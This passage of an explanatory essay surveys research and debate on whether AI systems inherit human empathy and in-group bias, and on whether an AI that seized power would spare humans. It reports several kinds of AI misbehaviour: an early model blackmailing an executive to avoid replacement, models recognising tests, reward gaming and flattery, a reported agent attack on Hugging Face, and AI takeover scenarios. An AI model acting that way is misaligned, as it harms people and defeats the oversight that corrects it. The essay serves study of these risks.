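Human-like emotion can also make a model behave badly. In one test, an early version of the model played a company's AI assistant that was about to be replaced. It discovered that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair and blackmailed him 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it much rarer.

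The researchers weren't testing Millidge's theory, but one of their results bears on it. The model used almost unrelated patterns for the speaker's emotions and those of the other party in the conversation. This looks like the separation between self and other that Millidge thought would be too inefficient to arise naturally. But the "speaker" patterns were nearly the same whether the speaker was the human or the AI. The model therefore did not seem to have separate emotion concepts for people and for itself, which fits the idea that it built its own character from human material.

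### Whether the caring would last

In 2026 a critic of this approach compared such an AI to an actor. The actor follows a man whose mother is dying and learns to copy his grief so well that nobody can tell them apart. Then a doctor offers to cure her for $100,000. The son gives everything he has, but the actor refuses to pay because she isn't his mother. The critic expects an AI's caring to fail similarly once the AI has far more power and freedom than it had in training. If it only wanted to play a kind character, it might prefer simulated people who kept the conversation going over real people.

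Defenders reply that the comparison assumes an actor with his own aims behind the role. A model that has only learned to continue text has no such aims, so the character may be all there is. They add that character traits tend to spread to new situations. In a well-known example, which Byrnes discusses in *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), a model that researchers trained to write insecure computer code began to show a range of human vices. Kindness might spread in the same way.

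But developers train models further after imitation, and Byrnes thinks each later kind of training causes its own problem. A model that learns from human approval tends to flatter people. One that learns from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, may do anything that satisfies the check. One that learns from another AI's approval may try to trick that AI. This weakens the defenders' reply, because further training can give the model aims that did not come from imitation.

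Byrnes takes the argument further in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence. He agrees that today's language models aren't ruthless, because they imitate people, most of whom aren't ruthless. But he thinks an AI could go far beyond human knowledge only by pursuing goals and keeping whatever works, and that doing so would gradually weaken what it had learned from imitation. A commenter objected that humans also pursue goals and make discoveries without becoming ruthless, so an AI that began with human-like motives might keep them. Neither view can be tested yet, because no superintelligence exists.

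Experiments could test the actor comparison on a smaller scale by giving models a lot of freedom in a simulated world. But models often recognize tests. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail experiment because the final version was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone.

### Which group boundaries an AI would inherit

Millidge's theory predicts that an AI would favor some beings over others, but not necessarily the ones humans favor. It would care most about whatever it represented as most like itself, which might be other AIs. It would have no particular reason to care more about one nation or race than another unless its training made some people seem more similar to it.

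In Byrnes's model, the limits of an AI's empathy depend on what programmers build. They could leave out the enemy setting and use detectors for human faces and voices to direct the AI's sympathy toward people. Byrnes leans toward having it care specifically about people, and about animals only as far as people want it to. The AI might still draw its moral circle in the wrong place, and be as indifferent to humans as most humans are to bacteria, or waste resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

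Yudkowsky and Soares give no reason to expect an AI to limit its kindness to certain groups, as humans do, because on their account it would lack kindness altogether. It might treat all nations alike because it cared about none of them.

Only the view that models learn to care from human text directly predicts that an AI would inherit human favoritism. A model that learns from books and conversations how kind people comfort a friend also learns how people talk about rivals and foreigners. Further training may reduce this favoritism, and experiments can measure how much remains. It is harder to predict whether such a model would count itself among humans. Most human writing treats humans as "us," but much of the writing about AI portrays it as separate and often hostile. Millidge similarly said in reply to a commenter that whether an AI sees itself as close to humans will depend partly on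 how its training data portray AI.

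## Whom language models treat as their own group

Experiments can show fairly directly whether language models have picked up human favoritism. It is harder to tell whether a model treats humans as part of its own group, because a model writes as whatever character the prompt describes. The same model may favor Christians when told it is a Christian and ChatGPT when told it is ChatGPT.

### Bias copied from human text

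In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2023), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 56 models each write 2,000 sentences that began with "We are" or "They are." The models included GPT-3, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral. A separate program then classified the sentences as positive, neutral or negative. One older model wrote "We are a group of talented young people," and another used crude language to call "them" stupid.

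| Source of the sentences | Increase in the odds of a positive sentence after "We are" | Increase in the odds of a negative sentence after "They are" |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 93% | 115% |
| Human text from the web | 68% | 69% |
| Small older models | 86% | 82% |
| The same small models after training on partisan tweets | 361% | 550% |

Most individual models were statistically indistinguishable from the human average. Hu and colleagues' experiments with tweets by American Republicans and Democrats show that training text can cause the bias. When they removed both the positive sentences about "us" and the negative sentences about "them" from the tweets, training on the remaining text left one model about as biased as before, or less so.

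Further training as an assistant reduced the bias somewhat. Among models of the same size, those with this training wrote about "them" with less hostility but did not reliably write about "us" with less warmth. In the version published in 2024, Hu and colleagues extended the test to 77 models and found the bias in nearly all of those without assistant training but in only some of those with it.

In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in Mandarin on ten Chinese models, which also treated "us" and "them" differently. According to the paper's 2026 version, assistant training often narrowed the gap in tone but had less effect on toxic language.

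These sentences are good evidence that models copy human writing, but they can't show whether a model treats humans as its own group. One model apologized on behalf of "us" for an inconvenience, as a company's customer service might. It was continuing the kind of text that people write, so "us" referred to humans.

### Playing an insider or an outsider

Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, assigned identities to language models. A prompt might tell a model that it was a white person, describe how a Black person felt sad after a job rejection, and ask it to rate the intensity of that sadness from 0 to 100. The study used 6,050 events that people had reported, and varied the race, nationality or religion assigned to both the model and the person feeling the emotion.

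The smallest Llama model tested, Llama-3.1-8B, gave ratings about 27 points higher on average when both people had the same race or ethnicity. Mistral-7B and Qwen-2-7B generally showed smaller gaps. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the gap almost vanished, and for religion it sometimes reversed.

This looks more like acting than a bias of the model's own. When Hou and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to stick strictly to its character, the gap between its ratings of compatriots' and foreigners' emotions rose from about 29 points to about 74. Few people, even prejudiced ones, think foreigners feel that little. The model also seems to have drawn on what it had learned about particular conflicts, since it gave its lowest rating for any pair of nationalities when it played a Palestinian judging an Israeli's emotions.

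Rating someone's sadness is also closer to perspective taking than to empathy, and Hou and colleagues don't think models can empathize. The models' ratings showed a gap between groups, but in the Eagles and Rattlers experiments, competition did not change people's predictions of how others would feel. All four models date from 2024, and the study did not include ChatGPT or Claude.

### How models weigh animals

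Models may also have copied the human ranking of species. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually recognized speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. When forced to choose, the models saved one human over several animals more often than people did. They were also more willing to justify harm to farmed animals than to other animals, a distinction they could easily have learned from human writing.

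The models were less speciesist than people in one respect. When a human and an animal had equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference for the human, whereas most participants in *Humans first* still chose the human over an equally able chimpanzee. The models may have been ranking by mental ability more than by species, which would protect humans only while they have the most capable minds. However, these results come from hypothetical questions put to models released in 2025 or earlier.

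### Dividing points between AIs and humans

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted Tajfel's minimal group experiments to test the divide between AIs and humans more directly. They set up 64 agents, AI programs that make decisions and keep notes on them. Each agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and played a student at the same school, with a name, interests and a personality.

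In one version, Wang and colleagues split the agents at random into two groups. In the other, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that everyone in the other group was human. Like Tajfel's boys, each agent repeatedly chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others. The options ranged from the best for the first recipient to the best for the second. On one page, for example, option 1 gave the first recipient 18 points and the second 6, and option 7 gave each of them 12.

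The pages differed in how much the second recipient lost when the agent helped the first. The table shows the average choice when only the first recipient belonged to the agent's own group. An even-handed agent should choose about 7, and a lower number means the agent favored its own group.

| Outsider's loss for each point the insider gains | Average option when the outsider was an AI | Average option when the outsider was human |
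|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

Agents clearly favored their own group over another group of agents. On the middle page, their average choice gave about 15 points to the insider and 9 to the outsider, slightly more lopsided than the average choice of Tajfel's boys on a similar page. The bias was strongest when it hurt the outsider least. One agent gave its groupmate 19 points and took 14 from the outsider. Its stated reason was to support its own group most. When both recipients came from the same group, agents chose options close to the middle, so they weren't simply favoring one end of the page.

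The favoritism disappeared when the other group was human. Over repeated rounds, agents grew more biased against other agents but fairer toward humans. Wang and colleagues think the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which overrides its usual bias toward its own group. They report that the bias persists when agents are uncertain whether the others are human, but they tested this only by giving agents false beliefs, which brought the bias back.

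The title therefore overstates the main result, since agents with correct information did not treat humans worse than AIs. It is also unclear whether the agents ever thought of AIs as their own kind, because they were playing students whose loyalty was to Group A or Group B. Telling them that the other group was human may have interrupted the school story and made the model act more like an ordinary assistant. Tajfel's experiment was also almost certainly in the model's training data, so the model may have been reproducing a famous result.

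Agents built on models other than gpt-4o-mini also favor their own group. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, ran 500-turn simulations with agents from six model families. The agents trusted members of their own group more, but only when group labels were visible. The bias affected whom agents helped or dealt with, not which kinds of action they took, so counting actions alone would not have revealed it.

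### Whose wrong answers models follow

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, truthfully told models that they were AIs, which avoids the problem of the imaginary students. Twelve models answered multiple-choice questions about science, logic and the lengths of lines. The researchers then repeated the questions that a model had answered correctly, but first showed the model the same wrong answer from seven scripted participants. Only the participants' labels changed.

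When the participants had no labels, models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The table shows how labels changed this rate.

| Groups | Wrong answer from the model's own group | Wrong answer from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AIs and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Models followed their own side slightly more and the other side much less, even when only a color distinguished the two. People react more strongly to group membership. In a 1990 experiment, people went along with an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time when groups played no part, 58% when the answer came from their own group and 8% when it came from another.

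Models followed fellow AIs more than unlabeled participants, but they didn't clearly discount humans. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the models to take people's opinions seriously. Or the models may have treated unlabeled participants as human, in which case a human label added no information. Either way, the models did not treat humans like an ordinary outgroup. They resisted humans less than they resisted GPT models, even though GPT models are also AIs.

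The models may also have followed AIs because they expected AIs to be good at quizzes. Everett and colleagues raised a similar doubt about human money games. But such expectations can't explain the effect of the colors, since the name "Group Blue" gives no reason to expect its members to know more about science.

When six AIs gave the wrong answer and a human gave the right one, models chose the AIs' answer more often than when no human answered. The effect was even larger when the dissenter was an outsider from another color group or model family. A dissenter may draw attention to the boundary between the groups, making the model rely on it more.

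Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects. They then followed unlabeled participants only 6.7% of the time, and whether a participant was an AI, a human or another family's model had effects too small to distinguish from chance. Only the colors still made a small difference. The twelve models came from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and 3, and Qwen2.5 families, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models usually reason before they answer, which may protect them from these effects, though Soffer and colleagues point out that companies often limit reasoning to save money.

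Similar personalities can have the same effect as labels. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B play people with detailed backgrounds. The models accepted wrong answers more often from characters similar to the ones they were playing. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also largely ignored correct answers from dissimilar characters. The bias nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the background descriptions, and it decreased when they told the models to judge only the logic of an answer.

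### Preference for AI writing and for oneself

A model might favor AIs even when no text is labeled as AI-written, if it prefers the way they write. Walter Laurito and colleagues tested this in *AI–AI bias* (2025) with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several models with public weights. The models chose between products, academic papers and films, each described by either a person or a language model. They tended to choose the items that a language model had described. Human judges liked the AI descriptions less than the models did, so better writing doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

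This bias could harm people who write their own job applications, for example, but a model could have it without any idea of "us." A model writes in a certain style because its training rewarded that style, so it may well rate it highly in someone else's work. Similarly, a person who learned to write from one teacher might prefer the writing of that teacher's other students without knowing who wrote it.

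Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested whether models favor themselves by name. They gave models words such as "love," "peace," "hate" and "war" and asked them to match each word with one of two AI systems. When used through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all matched most of the good words with themselves and most of the bad words with their rivals.

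GPT-4o's preference disappeared when Lehr and colleagues accessed the model through the interface that programmers use. Nothing there identified the model as ChatGPT, and it didn't seem to identify itself that way, so the researchers could assign it an identity. The table shows how often its answers favored GPT over Gemini, where 50% would mean no preference.

| Identity given to GPT-4o | Answers favoring GPT |
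|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| ChatGPT | 94% |
| Gemini | 0.2% |

The model favored even a made-up system called Kingo when the prompt said that the model was Kingo. Models from four other families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral) also changed their preferences when their supposed identity changed.

The bias also appeared in practical advice, but was weaker. When GPT-4o's supposed identity was ChatGPT, it rated a job candidate who praised GPT 5.17 out of 7 on average and one who praised Gemini 4.98. When its supposed identity was Gemini, it rated the candidate who praised Gemini slightly higher. Across all the tests of job candidates, security software and medical chatbots, the responses favored the option linked to the model's supposed identity about 66% of the time.

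Lehr and colleagues doubt that the models were only playing a role, because telling them to be neutral barely reduced the bias. Models with no assigned identity also matched good words with "me" and bad words with "them." But a model could learn to link "me" with good words from human writing, much as Hu's models did with "we." One sentence can also transfer the preference to a rival, so it doesn't much resemble attachment to oneself. Nor is a model treating AIs as one group when it gives Gemini all the bad words.

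### Habit and loyalty

Loyalty usually means standing by a particular group despite having something to lose and a reason to switch sides. The models in these experiments had nothing to lose, and most changed sides as soon as the prompt assigned them a different group. Soffer and colleagues describe their models' bias as a trace of human behavior without the motive behind it. People had reasons to trust their own group, such as surviving and protecting their reputation, but a model can learn which words and choices usually follow a group label without having those reasons. This would also explain why a little reasoning removed most of the effect.

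The contrast with people is not quite so sharp, however, because Tajfel's boys had belonged to their groups for only a few minutes and may also have been following a learned norm. People develop stronger loyalties when they live and work with a group for years. An experiment that assigns groups with a one-sentence label can't show whether an AI with a long memory and lasting partners would do the same. In Wang's simulation, agents that kept notes on earlier rounds became more biased over time, which is weak evidence that habits can reinforce themselves.

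An AI that favors other AIs out of habit can do harm even if it feels nothing for them. When reviewing computer code, for example, it might agree with three other AIs and dismiss the one human who noticed the mistake. But this habit should be easier to correct than real loyalty, because the AI would have no reason to resist the correction.

The most suggestive case comes from outside these experiments. Soffer and colleagues mention investigations of a 2026 incident in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents called themselves "the swarm" and "the collective," strongly pressured each other to conform, and in some cases accepted their own destruction for the group's sake. No experimenter had assigned them to a group, and their self-sacrifice at least looks like loyalty. But they could have learned both the names and the self-sacrifice from science fiction,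 and solidarity among agents working on the same task doesn't show that they would side with AIs in general against people.

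## What follows if an AI has human-like empathy but humans are not its group

Favoritism among AIs would matter most if AIs also had power over people. An AI that could do as it liked with humans might have the same empathy that humans have and still treat them badly, because humans often treat outsiders badly. As a list of premises, the worry is:

1. Human empathy only weakly restrains powerful people from harming outsiders.
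2. An AI might inherit this pattern.
3. It might not count humans as insiders.
4. Its inherited empathy alone would therefore not protect humans.

Two of the premises contain a "might," so they support the more cautious conclusion that humans couldn't count on such empathy to protect them.

### Testing the premises

The history of conquest and mass killing supports the claim that empathy is a weak restraint. Major Trapp wept at Józefów and still passed on the order to shoot. Experiments suggest a milder limit on empathy, since people usually feel less for outsiders but rarely feel nothing. So the restraint is weak but not absent, and it matters how much restraint an AI would need.

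Whether an AI would inherit the human pattern is much less certain. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI to have no kindness at all, which would put humans in more danger than human-like empathy would. Humans would be safer only if an AI's concern for others were better than a human's. Byrnes hopes programmers could achieve this by copying only the kinder human drives.

He also gives a more general reason for hope in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. If humans can bring about a good future, he argues, AIs that resemble them closely enough probably can too, and if humans can't, the outlook is bad anyway. But a future can be good for the group in charge and disastrous for everyone else, as it was in Spanish America.

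So far, experiments give little sign that language models treat humans as an ordinary outgroup, though one sentence in a prompt can change whom a model favors. Rivalry may also matter more than being an outsider, as it did for the Eagles and Rattlers. An AI could come to see humans as rivals, because they might shut it down or build another AI to compete with it.

### Christiano's case for a little kindness

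Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2023 online exchange with Soares that even a very small amount of kindness might be enough to keep humans alive. By "kindness" he meant the share of its resources that a powerful agent would spend on helping weaker beings get what they want. He argued that humans collectively would give far more than a millionth of their resources to whatever weak beings happen to exist, and he thought it would be strange to feel sure that AIs would be a million times less kind.

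His figure for humans is plausible. The world economy produces somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of that is roughly $100 million, and Americans alone spend more than a thousand times that amount on their pets. Pets are a favorable example, though, because people choose which animals to keep and enjoy their company.

Christiano gives several reasons to expect some kindness from an AI. The more loosely connected preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least one of them is kind. A preference that uses only a trillionth of an agent's resources also puts the agent at too small a disadvantage for evolution or training to remove it. And developers reward AIs for behaving kindly and train them to imitate people, whereas no one guided human evolution toward kindness.

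Yudkowsky traced human kindness to about ten accidents of biology and history, and concluded that an AI was very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano replies that if so many separate influences can push a mind toward kindness, other kinds of mind will probably have some of their own. This is a good reply to the idea that kindness is a fluke, but it rests on a single example, since humans are the only species anyone has seen with this much power.

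He concedes that an AI would eventually lose its kindness if developers kept training it in situations where kindness was a serious handicap. He also thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and that humanity should try hard to prevent one even if nobody would die.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

A millionth sounds like almost nothing, but Earth also uses very little of what the solar system has to offer. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and would have to leave a gap for Earth's daylight. By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere with a radius of about 150 billion meters. Earth blocks a disc with a radius of about 6.4 million meters. The disc's area divided by the sphere's is

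π(6.4 × 10⁶)² / 4π(1.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output.

| Share of the Sun's output that the AI gives to humans | Compared with the sunlight Earth receives now |
|---|---|
| A millionth | About 2,200 times as much |
| A billionth | About 2.2 times as much |
| A trillionth | About 1/450 as much |

An AI as kind as Christiano thinks humans are could easily spare the sunlight Earth receives. One a million times less kind could not, though it might still keep people alive. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 billion watts. A trillionth of the Sun's output is nearly 500 times that. Growing food would waste most of the energy, but people might survive in shelters on a dark planet.

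Yudkowsky did the calculation to argue against a different claim, that an AI would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big. The same fraction of French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

The essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, where readers objected that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. But Arnault picks his own causes, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame. One reader added that humans would only be asking to keep what they already have, like the founder of a tiny company who asks the billionaire who seized it for a pension of $77 a year. Yudkowsky is right that wealth makes generosity easier without supplying a motive for it. This doesn't refute Christiano, who argues that an AI would probably have the motive.

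For an AI with ambitions beyond the solar system, the main drawback of keeping humans alive might be a delay to its industrial expansion. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and would use up well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach.

One critic replied that a billionth of the resources within an AI's reach could still be a whole galaxy. A man who likes jazz a hundred times as much as opera may never go to the opera, rather than spending 1% of his evenings there. An AI could likewise prefer that humans survive but never act on that preference, because it would always rather have the galaxy. Christiano's argument works only if the AI sets aside a share of its resources for kindness, however rich it becomes. Many people give to charity in roughly this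 way, but nobody knows whether an AI would.

### Soares's reply

Soares accepts that an AI might well give people an enjoyable future if it spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. But he objects that most of the many ways to care about someone could turn out badly for that person.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky give examples of how an AI's care could go wrong. An AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity to end. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

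Human concern for nature has some of these features. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another part of the supplement, points out that people campaign for pandas while less appealing species, such as the giant earwig, die out unnoticed. Many nature lovers would also change nature if they could, for example by stopping flies from laying their eggs in living flesh. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly breed humans who never felt lonely or who had no music.

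Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes finding out what the other person wants. Someone who learns that his help is unwelcome will usually try something else, and if he can't tell what would be welcome, he can leave the person alone.

That describes kindness between friends better than kindness between the strong and the weak. British officials freed captives from slave ships and then bound many of them to years of unpaid work. Las Casas defended the Indians but wanted to convert them to Christianity. In both cases the weaker people could say what they wanted, and people who cared about them overruled them or planned to change them. Still, unwanted help is usually better than death. Soares said during the exchange that he had become somewhat more inclined to think an AI would keep humans and alter them instead of killing them.

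Another participant doubted that an AI would stay kind to existing beings after reflection, because it might see no reason to favor the people who happen to be alive over better or happier beings that it could create in their place. Christiano replied that some utilitarians reason this way, but most people do not. Caviola and Capraro found that deliberation made people favor humans over animals more strongly, which gives the doubt a little support. Their result shows that reflection can reduce the weight that the powerful give to the weak, though none of the people in the study concluded that existing animals should be replaced.

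### Kindness that stops at the group

Christiano's estimate is for humanity as a whole, so it doesn't show how unevenly people spread their kindness. A critic in a later round of the debate argued that human kindness depends on whom people count as their own and can be zero for everyone else. Humanity produced both Gandhi and Hitler, and millions of ordinary people went along with each. An AI that learned from human examples could end up anywhere in that range, so even if people knew it had inherited human kindness, they would know little about how it would treat them.

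The force of this objection depends on how many AIs hold power. If many different AIs shared it, some would probably be kind, and a few could provide enough resources to protect all humans, just as a few donors can keep an animal shelter open. If one AI or many copies of it held all the power, humans might have no kind AI to protect them. Having many AIs might not help either if they were racing each other to expand, because those that used no resources on humans would have more to expand with.

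Human-like motives could also include cruelty. One reader of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* asked why an AI with a trillionth's worth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth's worth of pleasure in its enemies' suffering. Christiano had set spite aside, fairly for his debate, because he was answering people who expected AIs to be indifferent. But an AI that inherited the whole pattern of human motives might feel schadenfreude. If it saw humans as rivals, it could treat them worse than an AI that felt nothing.

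### Why a little concern can give no protection

Concern for the weak protects them only when it outweighs what the strong would gain by harming them. Suppose a shopper would pay up to 50 cents more for a dozen eggs to keep the hens out of cages. If cage-free eggs cost 30 cents more, she buys them. If they cost a dollar more, she buys eggs from caged hens, although she cares about the hens just as much. This is also how people can love their pets and still buy meat from factory farms.

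Sunlight might be the smallest part of what an AI would give up by sparing humans. Suppose it controls the Sun's output and thinks that leaving humans free carries a 1% risk of losing all of it, because they might build a rival AI. The expected loss is 1% of the Sun's output, which is about 22 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources for humans would leave them their sunlight but wouldn't take this risk. It might disarm them instead of killing them, if disarming them were as quick and reliable.

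Redwood Research draws a similar distinction. A slight wish to keep humans alive could stop an AI from killing them as a side effect of its industry, for example by boiling the oceans. It would do much less to prevent deaths during the takeover if killing people made the AI more likely to win.

Redwood Research guesses that an AI that had seized power would be about 85% likely to have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. The motive could come from its own preferences or from a deal with others who care about humans, such as aliens it might meet one day. Redwood Research estimates a chance of about 70% that this motive would exist and be enough to prevent mass death from industry. After adding the other dangers, it expects a takeover to kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. A commenter who shared many of the same intuitions put the chance of even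 slight caring at no more than 10 to 15%, and nobody has data that could settle the disagreement.

### How the comparison with animals breaks down

The comparison with farmed animals is too gloomy in some ways. Chickens had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people choose what to train AIs on and which behavior to reward. An AI that has learned from human writing can also understand people far better than people understand fish, and people can tell it what they want. But being understood doesn't always get a group what it asks for. The Moriori explained in writing why their land should be returned, and they got almost none of it back.

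An AI might also have nothing to gain by exploiting people. Farmers confine hens because they want eggs, and Leopold's agents took hostages because they wanted rubber. A very capable AI could probably build machines that did any job better than a human, so it would have no use for slaves.

People often treat outsiders better when they need them, but an AI that had no use for human slaves would have no use for human partners either. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that some horses survived the arrival of engines because they were still useful, and others because their owners loved horses. They don't think humans could stay useful to an AI that had better uses for their matter and energy, so the only remaining hope is that the AI would care about humans.

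Trade might not solve this problem, though some people expect it to. According to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that the law doesn't show that the stronger side gains more by trading than by taking what the weaker side owns. Europeans could trade with Native Americans, but many of them wanted the land more than anything its owners had to sell. A reader objected that Yudkowsky ignored what the stronger side would lose by fighting people who resist. That criticism is fair while AIs are only somewhat stronger than humans, but those losses would shrink as AIs pulled further ahead.

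Humans who were neither useful nor threatening to an AI would be more like wild animals than hens. Optimists find this reassuring, because most species live alongside humans without much conflict. People could probably wipe out many kinds of jellyfish, for example, but have little reason to. Human indifference has been much worse, however, for animals living in forests that people wanted to clear.

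Readers of Yudkowsky's essay also argued over a comparison with national parks. Earth is only a small part of the solar system, so an AI could set it aside while giving up little. But people tend to put parks on land with little economic value. Earth might eventually be like that for an AI with access to other planets, but the AI's first factories would be here, so it would have to give up the most to spare Earth at the start.

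### Restraint toward beings with different values

An AI might also spare humans because it respected their right to be left alone, whether or not it cared about them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this kind of restraint in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). "Clippy" is a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to turn everything into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power might destroy humanity too, to turn people's atoms into something happier. He doesn't think a decent person would do this, because decent people give some weight to what others want and respect the boundaries around others' lives and property.

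Carlsmith imagines a community of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their spare money making paperclips. Their neighbors may think this is a waste but have no right to seize the paperclip makers' garages. Someone who woke up in a world of peaceful aliens with the same hobby should mostly leave them alone, even if he could take over.

This tolerance has limits, such as not allowing people to torture a child in their own living room. Carlsmith also thinks it would be a catastrophic waste if the paperclip makers honestly acquired most of the universe and filled it with paperclips. But he considers that a very different kind of problem from someone killing everyone else and taking their things.

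Carlsmith describes moral restraint more than empathy, so an AI with a strong rule of this kind might be safe for humans even if it saw them as outsiders. But human rules have group boundaries too. The Nuer didn't extend their limits on violence to foreigners, and hardly anyone thinks a hen owns her eggs. Carlsmith admits it is hard to say who should count, and asks, for example, whether wild animals have a right to their territory.

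He leaves open whether AIs will have any such restraint, and is mainly interested in how humans should behave. He thinks they should try to be the kind of beings that aliens would not be afraid to create. That includes sharing influence with peaceful AIs whose interests matter morally. He argues that different values alone should not exclude them, since people don't exclude each other for that reason.

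Treating AIs this way could also benefit humans, because an AI with a fair place in society would have less reason to seize power. Carlsmith accepts that such arrangements work best between parties of roughly equal strength. He thinks there may be a crucial period when humans and AIs are closely enough matched for cooperation to be worthwhile, whereas Yudkowsky usually imagines a future in which one side has all the power. If they cooperated during such a period, humans would need some way to make the arrangement last after the AIs became stronger, since the Moriori's law of peace did not protect them from stronger neighbors.

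Developers might avoid much of the problem by not building AIs that pursue long-term goals of their own as hard as they can. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that alien motives are a serious danger in such AIs, but that developers don't have to build them. Yudkowsky thinks they will, because an AI that tries harder solves more problems and earns more money, and if one company holds back, another will go ahead. The only way he sees to prevent this is an international treaty that stops everyone from building superintelligence.
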